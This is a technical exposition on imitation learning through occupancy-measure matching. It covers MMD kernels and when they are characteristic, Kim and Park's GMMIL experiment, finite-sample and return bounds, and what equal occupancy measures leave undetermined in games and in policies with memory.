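A polynomial kernel of degree n compares all moments up to degree n, so it is equivalent to a finite list of features. The policy that chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with the Simpson's-rule probabilities has the same moments as the uniform policy up to degree 3. The kernel (1 + aa′)³ therefore gives an MMD of zero between them, while (1 + aa′)⁴ gives 1/120.

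The exponential kernel exp(z·z′) is an infinite sum that includes every power of z·z′ with a positive coefficient. It is universal on every compact subset of ℝᵈ, so its MMD between two distributions on such a set is zero only when they are equal. On all of ℝᵈ the kernel is unbounded, and its MMD is not defined for distributions with heavy tails.

A kernel can also fail to distinguish distributions because its input features discard information. A Gaussian kernel on learned features, like the one Drobyshevskiy and colleagues used, distinguishes all distributions of state-action pairs only if different pairs always have different features. In the extreme case, a Gaussian kernel on the state alone ignores actions, and its MMD between "always stay" and "always switch" is zero.

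### Multiplying a state kernel and an action kernel

States and actions are often different kinds of object, such as camera images and motor commands, so it is natural to choose a kernel for each and multiply them:

k((s,a),(s′,a′)) = k_S(s,s′) × k_A(a,a′).

The product of two characteristic kernels need not be characteristic. *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2018) proves this with an example that fits the running environment exactly. Its kernel on two points is 1 if the points are equal and −1 if they differ. Every vector x that sums to zero has the form (t, −t), and xᵀGx = 4t², where G is the kernel's Gram matrix. This is positive unless t = 0, so the kernel is characteristic. In the running environment, the same kernel is used for both the two states and the two actions.

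The product is 1 if the state and the action both match or both differ, and −1 if only one of them matches. This equals f(s,a) f(s′,a′), where f is 1 on (1,stay) and (2,switch), and −1 on (1,switch) and (2,stay). The kernel matrix therefore has rank 1, so the MMD is the difference between the two policies' scores on f. "Always stay" scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and "always switch" scores −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so their MMD is zero.

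The function f rewards an agent for heading to state 1 and penalises it for heading to state 2. The agent's score on f therefore depends only on its state occupancy, even though the product kernel includes an action kernel. The same is true of its score on the reward for the action "go to 1".

The product fails because neither factor's function space contains the constants. A product kernel's function space consists of sums of products of a state function and an action function. A reward that depends only on the state needs a constant action function, and one that depends only on the action needs a constant state function, so the space contains neither kind. If a state kernel and an action kernel are characteristic but not universal, they have ranks |S| − 1 and |A| − 1, and their product has rank (|S| − 1)(|A| − 1). This is below the minimum for separating occupancy measures if every state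 is reachable and there are at least two actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, the rank is 297 and the minimum is 300.

Adding 1 to each factor before multiplying solves the problem in a finite environment. The added 1 increases xᵀGx by the square of the sum of x's entries, which makes a characteristic kernel universal. In the example, each factor becomes 2 for equal points and 0 for different ones, and the product is four times the identity kernel.

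### Rules for choosing the factors

Szabó and Sriperumbudur prove that a product of kernels is universal if and only if every factor is. Their result covers continuous kernels on compact spaces and, more generally, bounded kernels whose values go to zero at infinity.

If such a product kernel is characteristic, it is also universal, provided each factor's space has at least two points. In the finite case, suppose the state kernel isn't universal, so that vᵀG_S v = 0 for some non-zero vector v. Take any non-zero vector w over the actions that sums to zero, and let x(s,a) = v(s)w(a). Then x is non-zero and sums to zero, but xᵀGx = (vᵀG_S v)(wᵀG_A w) = 0, so the product kernel isn't characteristic.

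For continuous, bounded, translation-invariant kernels on ℝᵈ, the product kernel is characteristic if both factors are. Its frequency weights are the product of the two factors' weights, so they have full support whenever both factors' weights do. For example, a Gaussian kernel on the state times a Laplacian kernel on the action is characteristic. If the state is continuous but the action comes from a finite list, a Gaussian kernel on the state times the identity kernel on the action is also characteristic, because both factors are universal.

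These rules guarantee more than imitation requires, since imitation only needs a kernel that separates occupancy measures. In a finite environment, for example, the within-state kernel is the product of the identity kernel on states and the centred kernel on actions. The action factor isn't universal, so the product isn't characteristic, but it still separates occupancy measures.

The product of two kernels that are only characteristic can still detect whether actions depend on states. Szabó and Sriperumbudur show that, under this product kernel, the MMD between a joint distribution and the product of its marginals is zero only if the two components are independent. Suppose an expert chooses actions without regard to the state, and a learner matches both the expert's state occupancy and its total frequency of each action. If the MMD between their occupancy measures is zero, the measures must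 be equal. The result doesn't cover "always stay" and "always switch" because their action frequencies differ. It can fail with three characteristic kernels, such as one for the state and one for each part of a two-part action.

Adding a state kernel and an action kernel is usually worse than multiplying them. The function space of the sum contains only additive rewards r(s) + u(a), however rich the two kernels are, and these rewards miss most of K in the example with 100 states and 4 actions.

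### Kim and Park's experiment

Kim and Park named their method generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL). In each round, the learner collects new runs, computes the witness function from its own state-action pairs and the expert's, and makes a limited change to its policy to lower the function's average value on its own pairs. The witness function needs no training, but evaluating it on n samples takes on the order of n² similarity calculations.

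The kernel was the sum of two Gaussians, each applied to the state and action joined into a single vector. One width was the median squared distance between pairs from the expert and the untrained learner, and the other was the median among the expert's pairs alone. A Gaussian on the joined vector is the product of a Gaussian on the state and a Gaussian on the action, so it is characteristic, and so is the sum of two such Gaussians. An MMD of exactly zero would therefore force the two distributions to be equal. The program compared undiscounted visit frequencies, because it weighted every time step equally. Kim and Park report that the difference in performance was negligible.

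GMMIL was tested on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and six used robots, the largest of which was a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 action dimensions. The comparison included Ho and Ermon's original GAIL, behavioural cloning, and two methods that matched linear features, one with Abbeel and Ng's cost class and one with Syed and Schapire's.

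GMMIL and GAIL both came close to the expert's return when they had enough demonstrations. With few demonstrations, GAIL did much worse on a reaching arm, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, while GMMIL did not decline significantly and outperformed GAIL by up to 41%. GMMIL also needed fewer rounds on most tasks. When both methods made five policy updates from each batch of runs, GMMIL converged stably, but GAIL made no meaningful progress on many tasks. The linear methods and behavioural cloning did poorly, especially on the simulated robots.

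The theory helps explain the weak results for linear features, which were the raw state and action values. For the humanoid, matching them fixes only 393 averages, and many ways of moving share the same average joint angles and torques. A match also doesn't guarantee the expert's return, because the standard rewards for these robots include a penalty on the squared action, which isn't linear in the raw values. A quadratic kernel would cover that penalty but would still compare only 77,814 averages. Optimisation may also be part of the explanation, if these methods failed to match even the linear features.

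The gap between GMMIL and GAIL has a different cause. An unrestricted discriminator and a characteristic kernel both force the occupancy measures to be equal when scores match exactly, so the gap must come from training with limited data. Kim and Park suspect that GAIL's discriminator trained poorly because it had far more learner samples than expert samples, and because the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides little training signal when the two distributions barely overlap. They add that later work on adversarial training could improve GAIL, so the 41% compares GMMIL with the 2016 algorithm, not with adversarial imitation in general.

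The experiment also measured return, which doesn't show how closely the occupancy measures matched. MMD can be small between policies that behave differently, and Kim and Park warn that statistical tests based on it lose power as the number of dimensions grows. They saw no sign of this problem in their tasks but thought it could arise with images.

### A kernel reward model for large populations

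Kernels can also describe an unknown reward the learner wants to recover. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) does this for mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent's rewards and transitions depend on how the population is distributed over the states. The experts are in equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its policy while the population stays the same.

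Alkır and colleagues assume that the reward lies in the function space of a kernel on states, actions and population distributions. They look for the most random policy that matches the experts' state distribution and mean embedding. Any policy that matches both earns the experts' average reward, so it is also an equilibrium policy. This argument only requires the true reward to lie in the function space. If the kernel is also characteristic, the learner has to reproduce the experts' occupancy measure, which here consists of undiscounted long-run frequencies.

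In the paper's example, each consumer uses one of two service providers, prefers one of the two, and in each period stays or switches. The current and preferred providers define four states, and the two actions give eight state-action pairs. The reward model uses a Gaussian kernel centred on each pair. Since the pairs have different encodings, the 8 × 8 kernel matrix is strictly positive definite, and the kernel is universal as long as the population distribution is fixed at the experts' value. The difference space has only four dimensions, so the kernel's rank of eight is twice the rank required.

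After 80,000 training steps, every action probability was within 0.066 of the experts'. The largest error was for consumers who use provider 2 but prefer provider 1. The experts always change provider in that state, while the learned policy does so 93.5% of the time. An exact match would have removed this error, so the kernel isn't responsible for it. When training stopped, the size of the gradient, which measures the remaining mismatch in state frequencies and mean embeddings, was still 0.016. Because the experts' policy is deterministic, the fitted reward has to keep growing as the learned policy approaches the experts', as in Ho and Ermon's entropy-regularised problem.

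## Near-matches and finite samples

A learner rarely matches an expert's scores exactly, because training stops before the match is perfect and the expert's scores are estimates from a limited number of recordings. Even if the scores differ by at most a small ε, the occupancy measures may be far apart. In a finite environment, every family that separates occupancy measures limits this distance, though the limit may be loose. On a continuous space, common kernels give no such limit on the total variation distance.

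### Bounds in a finite environment

Take d features and the matrix M from the rank condition, which holds each feature's score on each vector in a basis of the difference space K. If the basis is orthonormal, the difference x = ρ − ρ′ has the same Euclidean length as its vector of coefficients c, and the score differences are the entries of Mc. When M has rank k, the dimension of K, its smallest singular value σ is the smallest length of Mc over all c of length 1. Therefore

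‖ρ − ρ′‖ ≤ ‖score differences‖ / σ.

For a kernel with matrix G, let λ be the smallest value of xᵀGx over vectors x in K of length 1, which is the smallest eigenvalue of G restricted to K. Since MMD² = xᵀGx,

‖ρ − ρ′‖ ≤ MMD / √λ.

If every state is reachable, neither bound can be improved, because a small step in the worst direction from the uniformly random policy's occupancy measure attains each bound.

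In the running example, suppose a learner's score is off by e₁ on "in state 1" and by e₂ on "switch in state 1". Its error at (1,stay) is then e₁ − e₂. Writing y for its error at (2,switch), the flow constraint for state 1 gives

e₁ = γ (e₁ − e₂ + y), so y = e₁(1 − γ)/γ + e₂.

At γ = 0.9 this multiplies e₁ by 0.11, and at γ = 0.1 by 9. The smallest singular value falls from about 0.50 to about 0.074, so the worst-case factor for the whole occupancy measure rises from 2 to nearly 14.

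The pair of features separates at both discount factors, but at γ = 0.1 the first step has most of the weight, before any action has had an effect. The occupancy of state 1 then lies between 0.45 and 0.55 for every policy, so an error of 0.01 is a tenth of the range. At γ = 0 every state-only reward is a shaping reward, and the pair no longer separates.

A simpler bound applies to one reward at a time. If the scores on F match within ε, and a reward is a weighted sum of members of F plus a shaping reward, then the scores on that reward match within ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a constant in place of the shaping reward. For γ = 0.9, the earlier formula for the indicator of (1,stay) has weights −10 and 9 on the two switch indicators, so errors of ε in those two scores can become an error of 19ε in ρ(1,stay). Adding the two stay indicators to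 F doesn't affect exact matches, but it reduces the factor from 19 to 1.

Using more random features than necessary also helps. In the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, 300 normally distributed features separate with probability 1, but the smallest singular value of the resulting square matrix is typically a few hundredths. With 600 features, it is about √600 − √300, or 7.

The width of a kernel matters in a similar way. Suppose a very wide Gaussian kernel on the four pairs of the running example is 1 for identical pairs, 0.99 for pairs that differ only in state or only in action, and 0.99² for pairs that differ in both. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001, so two arbitrary distributions can differ by up to 100 times their MMD. On K the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.009 and the factor is only 10.6, because the flow constraints rule out the worst direction.

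Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that the MMD goes to zero as a Gaussian kernel becomes extremely wide or extremely narrow. (The narrow case requires distributions without point masses.) They suggest taking the largest MMD over a range of widths. If at least one kernel in the range is characteristic, this maximum is still zero only when the distributions are equal.

### From occupancy errors to action errors

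A small error in the occupancy measure can hide a large error in the policy at a rarely visited state. Write d(s) and d′(s) for the two state occupancies. Splitting ρ(s,a) − ρ′(s,a) into a part due to the actions and a part due to the visits gives

|π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| ≤ (|ρ(s,a) − ρ′(s,a)| + |d(s) − d′(s)|) / d(s).

The expert who stays in state 1 and switches in state 2 has an occupancy of only 0.05 in state 2. A learner who makes the wrong choice there 10% of the time differs from this expert by less than 0.006 in every entry of the occupancy measure.

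Conversely, over long horizons, small differences in actions can produce large differences in occupancy. Suppose an expert stands at the edge of a cliff and never steps off, while the learner steps off with probability 1% at each step and can't climb back. With γ = 0.99, the learner's occupancy of the edge is 0.01/(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.5. The learner therefore spends about half its discounted time at the bottom, even though 99% of its actions at the edge are correct.

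### No uniform bound on continuous spaces

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each new state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. There are two actions, a and b. One policy chooses between them with a fair coin flip in every state. Another divides the interval into an even number of parts of width h and always chooses a in the first part, b in the second, a in the third, and so on.

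The total variation distance between these two policies is 1 however fine the division, on the scale used earlier, where the maximum is 2. The alternating policy always uses the pairs it has selected, while the coin-flip policy uses them half the time, so the probability of this set of pairs differs by one half.

Their MMD nevertheless goes to zero. The difference between their scores on a reward f is half the integral of f(s,a) − f(s,b), with a plus sign on the parts where the second policy chooses a and a minus sign on the others. If f(s,a) − f(s,b) varies slowly, the contributions from neighbouring parts nearly cancel. For the kernel that multiplies exp(−(s − s′)²) by the identity kernel on actions, f(s,a) − f(s,b) changes at a rate of at most 2 for every f in the unit ball. Each pair of neighbouring parts then contributes at most 2h² to the integral, so adding the pairs and halving the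 total gives an MMD of at most h/2. With 100 parts the MMD is at most 0.005, compared with about 1.3 between "always a" and "always b".

So no constant C makes the total variation distance at most C times the MMD, even for this universal kernel. This is also true of every bounded continuous kernel, because the alternating policies' scores on each continuous reward approach those of the coin-flip policy. The Wasserstein distance has the same limitation, since half of the probability has to move a distance of about h, so the Wasserstein distance is also at most h/2.

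Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a smooth version of this example. They multiply a symmetric density by 1 + ½ sin(νπz), which adds a ripple whose frequency increases with ν. They drew 1,000 samples from each distribution and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The estimated squared MMD shrank towards zero as ν grew, for both a Gaussian and a triangle kernel, although the total variation distance stays near 0.32. With the triangle kernel, the estimate also dipped at the isolated frequencies where the kernel's Fourier transform is zero, which makes some differences hard to detect in a finite sample. The MMD shrinks because it only uses functions in the unit ball. A function that follows a rapid ripple has a large norm, so scaling it down to fit in the ball leaves only a tiny score difference.

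Whether this matters depends on the true reward. If that reward varies slowly with the state, the coin-flip and alternating policies earn almost the same return. If it is 1 for the alternating policy's action and 0 otherwise, then at γ = 0.9 the alternating policy earns a return of 10 and the coin-flip policy earns 5.

A neural network may be unlikely to learn such a policy, and restricting the class of policies restores a bound. In this environment, suppose the probability of choosing action a changes at a rate of at most L as the state changes. These policies form a compact set, so for any given total variation distance, a characteristic kernel's MMD has a positive minimum over all pairs at least that far apart. A small enough MMD therefore forces a small total variation distance, but how small the MMD must be depends on L.

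### When a small MMD means weak convergence

A weaker conclusion, weak convergence, often still holds. A sequence of occupancy measures converges weakly to ρ if its scores converge to those of ρ on every bounded continuous reward. The occupancy measures of the alternating policies converge weakly to that of the coin flip, so weak convergence does not guarantee that the policies become similar.

On a compact space, the MMD of a universal kernel goes to zero exactly when the measures converge weakly. The argument behind the density criterion shows that a vanishing MMD implies weak convergence. If a function g in the kernel's space is within ε of a continuous reward f everywhere, the scores on f differ by at most 2ε + ‖g‖ × MMD. The norm of g can grow very fast as ε shrinks, so this argument doesn't give a single rate of convergence for all rewards. The equivalence also holds for a continuous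 characteristic kernel, because adding 1 to the kernel makes it universal without changing the MMD between any two probability distributions.

Suppose a space is locally compact but not compact, and all functions in the kernel's space are continuous and vanish at infinity. The MMD then captures weak convergence exactly when the kernel is continuous and distinguishes all finite signed measures. A characteristic kernel, which need only distinguish probability distributions, is not enough. *Metrizing Weak Convergence with Maximum Mean Discrepancies* (Simon-Gabriel, Barp and colleagues, 2020) corrects an earlier statement by Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf that "continuous and characteristic" is the exact condition on every locally compact space, including ℝᵈ. The earlier statement holds for bounded kernels on compact spaces but fails on non-compact ones.

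Their construction gives a simple counterexample. Let an environment have one state, let the action be any real number, and let

k(a,a′) = g(a) exp(−(a − a′)²) g(a′), where g(a) = |a|/(1 + a²).

This kernel is characteristic, but g is zero at 0 and goes to zero at infinity, so the MMD can be small even when the learner's actions are far from the expert's. If the expert always chooses 0, a learner that always chooses 1 has an MMD of 0.5 from the expert, and one that always chooses 100 has an MMD of only 0.01. The MMD goes to zero as the learner's action grows without limit.

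The original proof wrongly assumed that a limit of probability distributions must have total probability 1, which is false when probability escapes to infinity in this way. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that a 1978 thesis by Guilbart already contained a counterexample, and show that the corrected condition depends on the functions vanishing at infinity. Adding 1 to the counterexample kernel makes it distinguish all finite signed measures, but the MMD between probability distributions doesn't change, so it is still a counterexample.

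Gaussian and Laplacian kernels on ℝᵈ meet the corrected condition, so the error doesn't affect the usual choices.

Imitation has a single target, the expert, so a test family may only need to distinguish the expert from everything else, not separate every pair. *Targeted Separation and Convergence with Kernel Discrepancies* (2022) studies when the MMD distinguishes one given distribution from all others in this way. If the bounded functions in the kernel's space are enough to distinguish it, then any sequence of distributions whose MMD to it goes to zero also converges weakly to it, provided no probability escapes to infinity. This holds for unbounded kernels too.

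Weak convergence does not guarantee that average rewards converge when the reward is unbounded. Suppose the expert always chooses 0, and the learner chooses n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The Gaussian MMD between them goes to zero as n grows. But if the reward is the negative of the action's size, the learner's average reward is always −1, while the expert's is 0.

### What finite samples can reveal

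A learner usually knows the expert's occupancy measure only through recorded runs. If each run stops with probability 1 − γ after every action, its last state-action pair is an independent sample from that measure. When γ = 0.9, each sample takes ten steps on average.

With m independent samples, the MMD between the sample and the true distribution is typically of order 1/√m. For a kernel with k(z,z) ≤ 1, the expected squared MMD is at most 1/m, because the sample's mean embedding is an average of m independent functions of norm at most 1. So with 10,000 samples, the root-mean-square MMD is at most 0.01, regardless of the state's dimension.

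Sriperumbudur and colleagues contrast this with two other distances. Estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge in ℝᵈ, but slowly when d is large. At a rate of m^(−1/d), halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many samples. Sample estimates of the total variation distance need not converge. If the true distribution has a density, it assigns probability zero to any finite set of samples, so its distance from the empirical distribution is always the maximum of 2.

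MMD's rate is fast partly because MMD gives little weight to fine differences. For the coin-flip policy and the alternating policy with 100 parts, the MMD under the kernel above is about 0.004. Detecting a difference that small takes tens of thousands of samples, and every tenfold increase in the number of parts multiplies the number of samples needed by 100.

Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for generative models, which also learn by matching a sample on a family F. Let the integral probability metric of F measure the error. A learner that minimises its distance to the sample then has an error of at most the sum of three terms:

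- the smallest error that any model in its class can achieve
- twice the distance between the sample and the true distribution
- the optimisation error, if training stops short of the minimum.

The middle term grows with the family because it depends on the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in F can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the samples. A richer family can detect more real differences between the learner and the expert, but also more accidental features of the sample. For an MMD with k(z,z) ≤ 1, the sampling term is at most 8.9/√m with 95% probability. The bound for a neural discriminator also falls as 1/√m, with a constant that grows with the number of parameters. Neither sampling term depends on how many models the learner can choose from.

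These bounds measure error on the family used for training, which favours small families, since a family of constant functions would have no error. For a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues use the bounded-Lipschitz distance, the largest score difference over functions that stay between −1 and 1 and change at a rate of at most 1. This distance goes to zero exactly when distributions converge weakly.

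If F consists of single ReLU neurons with weights of length 1, and the points lie in the unit ball of ℝᵈ, a score difference of ε bounds the bounded-Lipschitz distance by about ε^(2/(d+3)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.004 in two dimensions. With the 393 state and action values of the humanoid in Kim and Park's experiment, the bound is 0.93, which is almost no guarantee. Training directly on the bounded-Lipschitz distance barely helps in high dimensions, because with m samples its error falls as m^(−1/d), compared with m^(−1/(d+3)) for the neurons.

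### Why exact matching of a sample is impractical

Ho and Ermon reject exact matching of the recorded occupancy measure because it would forbid every unrecorded state-action pair and impose a constraint for each pair. Exact matching can also be impossible, even in the running example. Suppose the expert always stays, and by chance six of ten recorded runs start in state 1. The recorded frequencies are then 0.6 on (1,stay) and 0.4 on (2,stay). They violate the flow constraint for state 1, because 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6 is 0.59, not 0.6, so no policy has this occupancy measure.

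A learner could still match the recorded state occupancy, which puts 60% of discounted time in state 1. To do so, it would have to switch out of state 2 more often than out of state 1, by 0.1/9 of its discounted time. If it never switched out of state 1, it would switch on about 2.8% of its visits to state 2. The expert never switched, so the learner would be copying a chance imbalance in the recorded starting states.

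Ho and Ermon replace the exact constraints with a penalty that grows smoothly with the difference between the two occupancy measures. They prove that each convex penalty on the cost function in inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to a penalty of this kind. The choice of cost penalty determines how the difference is measured, for example by the Euclidean distance between feature averages in Abbeel and Ng's method or the Jensen–Shannon divergence in GAIL. The learner can then accept a small mismatch in exchange for more random behaviour, and it does not have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings.

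### Guarantees about return

If the family includes the true reward, a score error of ε lowers the return by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε in the running example. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, prove the corresponding result for tasks that last T steps. If the learner matches the expert's average reward per step within ε on every reward in the class, its total return falls short by an amount of order εT.

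They compare this with methods such as behavioural cloning, which check the learner's actions only in states the expert visited and whose loss can be of order εT². In the cliff example, suppose the learner steps off with probability εT at the first step and makes no other mistakes. Averaged over T steps of the expert's recordings, its action error is only ε. But when it falls, it loses about T in reward, so the expected loss is about εT². Reward matching would detect the time spent at the bottom, because it compares the states the learner itself visits with the expert's.

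A third group of methods queries the expert for its actions in the states the learner reaches. The loss is at most of order εHT, where H is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. This is as good as reward matching when recovery is quick, but H can be as large as T when recovery is impossible.

The bound for reward matching assumes that the learner has already reached an error of ε, which can be hard. At the edge of the cliff, a learner that steps off with probability κ each step loses about κT²/2 while κT is small. Its average error per step is then about κT/2, so keeping it below ε requires κ below about 2ε/T. Swamy and colleagues also note that reward matching can require a large search. If each of |A| actions leads to a new state, there are |A|ᵀ possible runs, and the learner has to account for how early actions affect all later states. Checking actions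 along the expert's path involves only |A|T choices. With four actions and ten steps, that is about a million runs versus 40 choices.

In the robot simulations, behavioural cloning also learned the task given enough data, so the worst case of εT² did not appear. A reward-matching method based on kernels needed much less data to learn a strong policy for a simulated running robot.

### Guarantees about behaviour

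None of these bounds on return measures how closely the learner's behaviour matches the expert's. On state-only rewards, for example, "always stay" and "always switch" have the same return, even though they never choose the same action.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) bound the difference between the expert's and the learner's behaviour in entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning with a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that the expert's policy is exactly optimal for one such reward plus the entropy bonus. They also require the smallest eigenvalue of a curvature matrix to be positive, so that different weights give different behaviour. After n recorded runs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole runs is then of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding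 rate for estimating the reward's weights is the best any method can achieve, again up to logarithmic factors.

The assumption explains how d feature averages can control behaviour in an environment where K has far more than d dimensions. Under deterministic transitions, the logarithm of a run's probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant, for every policy of this kind. The log-ratio of two such policies' probabilities therefore has the same form. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions sum to the difference between the two distributions' averages of this log-ratio. If the feature averages nearly match and the weights are not too large, the distributions over runs must nearly match too.

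If no reward in the class explains the expert, more recordings do not close the gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound then includes the divergence between the expert and the best policy in the class. If the expert always stays and the only feature is "in state 1", the best policy is again the uniformly random one, and its divergence from the expert is log 2, about 0.69, per step.

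## What equal occupancy measures leave undetermined

Two policies whose scores match on a separating family take each action in each state equally often, averaged over time and chance. They can still differ in states they never visit. If their actions depend on the past, they can also arrange the same actions differently over a run.

### Unvisited states

Suppose the agent in the running example always starts in state 1. The policies "always stay" and "stay in 1, switch in 2" then both have an occupancy of 1 on (1,stay), because neither reaches state 2. By the recovery formula, memoryless policies with equal occupancy measures can differ only in states they never reach, which is Theorem 1 of Bergerault and colleagues.

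For a single agent in a fixed environment, choices in unvisited states have no effect on the return. In a game they can matter, because another player can change strategy and bring play to those states. If the experts are in a Nash equilibrium that visits every state, a learner with the same occupancy measure has the same joint policy, so its Nash gap is zero. Theorem 2 shows that if some states are unvisited, the gap can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) even when the state-action occupancy measures are equal. In the earlier game from the same paper, only the state occupancies matched.

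Bergerault and colleagues adapt the game from *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Two players receive the same rewards and have three actions each. In the expert equilibrium, both choose their first action at the start, and play enters a branch where the reward is always 0. If player 1 chooses its second action instead, play reaches a junction. If player 1 then chooses its second action and player 2 its first, play enters a branch where the reward is 1 at every step. But both experts choose their third action at the junction, so neither player can reach that branch by changing only its own action.

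The learned policy differs from the expert's only at the junction, where both learned players choose their first action. Neither joint policy visits the junction, so the occupancy measures are equal. But against the learned player 2, player 1 can choose its second action twice and enter the rewarding branch. If the junction gives no reward, this raises player 1's return by γ²/(1 − γ), or 8.1 at γ = 0.9. Both players benefit from the deviation because they share rewards, but it shows that the learned policy is not an equilibrium.

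Bergerault and colleagues' version also gives a reward of 1 at the junction, which raises the gain to 9. But player 1 could gain by visiting the junction even against the expert, so the expert would not be in equilibrium. Tang and colleagues' original avoids this problem because it has no reward there.

More recordings of the same expert don't help, since none of them includes the junction. Tang and colleagues give guarantees both when the expert visits every state often enough and when the learner can ask the expert what it would do in states that a deviation reaches. Bergerault and colleagues add the case where each player's expert policy is the best choice whatever the others do. A player facing the learned policies then can't do better than by following its expert policy. If the occupancy measures match, play stays in the visited states, where everyone acts as the experts do, so the Nash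 gap is zero. With n players whose action probabilities differ from the experts' by at most ε on average over the expert's states, the gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)².

Comparing regret, the most that any player could gain by deviating, is a stricter test. Tang and colleagues prove that if two joint policies have equal regret on every reward function, with every deviation allowed, their occupancy measures are equal. This is because, when the reward is −1 on one state-action pair and 0 elsewhere, the best deviation avoids that pair, so the regret is proportional to how often the policy uses it. The game shows that equal occupancy measures don't guarantee equal regret. For a single agent they do, because the best achievable return doesn't depend on the policy the agent currently follows.

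### Policies with memory

The policies considered so far are memoryless, meaning they choose actions using only the current state. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened in the run. Its occupancy measure still satisfies the flow constraints, because the next state depends only on the current state and action, however the agent chose that action. So by the theorem of Syed and colleagues, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure.

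Derman and Strauch (1966) proved an early version of this result in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*. They showed that for every history-dependent rule, some rule that uses only the time and the current state gives every state-action pair the same probability at every step as the original rule does. The new rule takes each action with the original rule's average probability for that state and time, and induction over the steps shows that the probabilities agree.

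Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved the discounted version, in which the matching policy doesn't use the time either. Their theorem also covers infinite state and action spaces, and undiscounted problems that meet a finiteness condition. They knew of no earlier formal proof, but Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2018), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, cite related lemmas going back to Borkar in 1988.

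Memory therefore adds no new occupancy measures, and the same families separate them. It does add new behaviour. Suppose there is one state and two actions, a and b, with a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b. One policy flips a fair coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever, while the other flips a new coin at every step. Each has an occupancy of 0.5 on each action. At γ = 0.9 both have an expected return of 5, but the returns are distributed very differently:

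| Policy | Possible returns | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip at the start | 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 0 |
| A new flip at every step | Spread between 0 and 10, mostly near 5 | About 1.15 | About 2.7 |

The first policy needs memory only to repeat its first action. More generally, Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed in *A property of sequential control processes* that a single rule can reproduce the behaviour that results from any random choice of policy made before the run.

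The two scores are equal for every reward r(s,a), even if the family contains every function of state and action, because each score is the average of r under the occupancy measure and the two measures are equal. The variance of the return is the sum, over all pairs of steps t and u, of γᵗ⁺ᵘ times the covariance of the rewards at those steps. With one flip, every covariance is 1/4 and the variance is 100/4 = 25. With a new flip at each step, only the terms with t = u remain, and the variance is 0.25/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.32. The variances can differ because the occupancy measure records how often each action occurs without recording whether the same action occurs at two different steps.

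A reward that also depends on the previous action can distinguish the two policies. For example, a reward of 1 for repeating the previous action gives the one-flip policy a score of 0.9 and the other policy 0.45. Using such a reward amounts to adding the previous action to the state, and the two policies have different occupancy measures in this enlarged environment.

Policies with equal occupancy measures can differ even in how long their runs last. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, one action continues the run and the other ends it. Suppose a policy continues nine times and then stops, so every run has ten steps. At γ = 0.9, the memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability 0.059 at each step. Its runs average about 17 steps, though some end after one step. The longer average is possible because discounting gives late steps little weight.

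If γ > 0, two memoryless policies with equal occupancy measures have the same distribution over whole runs, so no objective based on that distribution can distinguish them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, including logical formulas about entire runs, but considers only memoryless policies, so this result applies to all the policies it considers.

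### Matching the distribution of returns

A risk-averse expert may base later choices on the reward it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study learners that aim to match the expert's whole distribution of returns, not only the average return. They consider finite environments with a fixed number of steps H, and mostly assume that the learner knows the expert's reward. They allow the expert's policy to depend on history, and measure the learner's error by the Wasserstein distance between its return distribution and the expert's.

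In the following three-step example, a policy needs memory to match the expert's distribution of total reward. The first step gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 or one that gives 0. Both lead to the same final state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The expert chooses the action that brings its total to exactly 1. A memoryless policy's choice can't depend on which state came before. If it chooses the two final actions with equal probability, it matches the expert's occupancy measure, but its total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Whatever probabilities it uses in the final state, the Wasserstein distance between its distribution of total reward and the expert's is 0.5.

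Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy can match the expert's return distribution exactly using only the current state, the step and the reward earned so far. This policy takes each action with the expert's average probability given those three values. The reward so far can take exponentially many values, so the algorithms round each reward to a multiple of a small number θ, which adds an error of at most Hθ.

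Their first algorithm estimates these probabilities directly from the expert's recordings. The second, which assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, estimates the expert's return distribution and uses a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. For an error of ε, it needs on the order of H²/ε² recordings, regardless of the number of states and actions.

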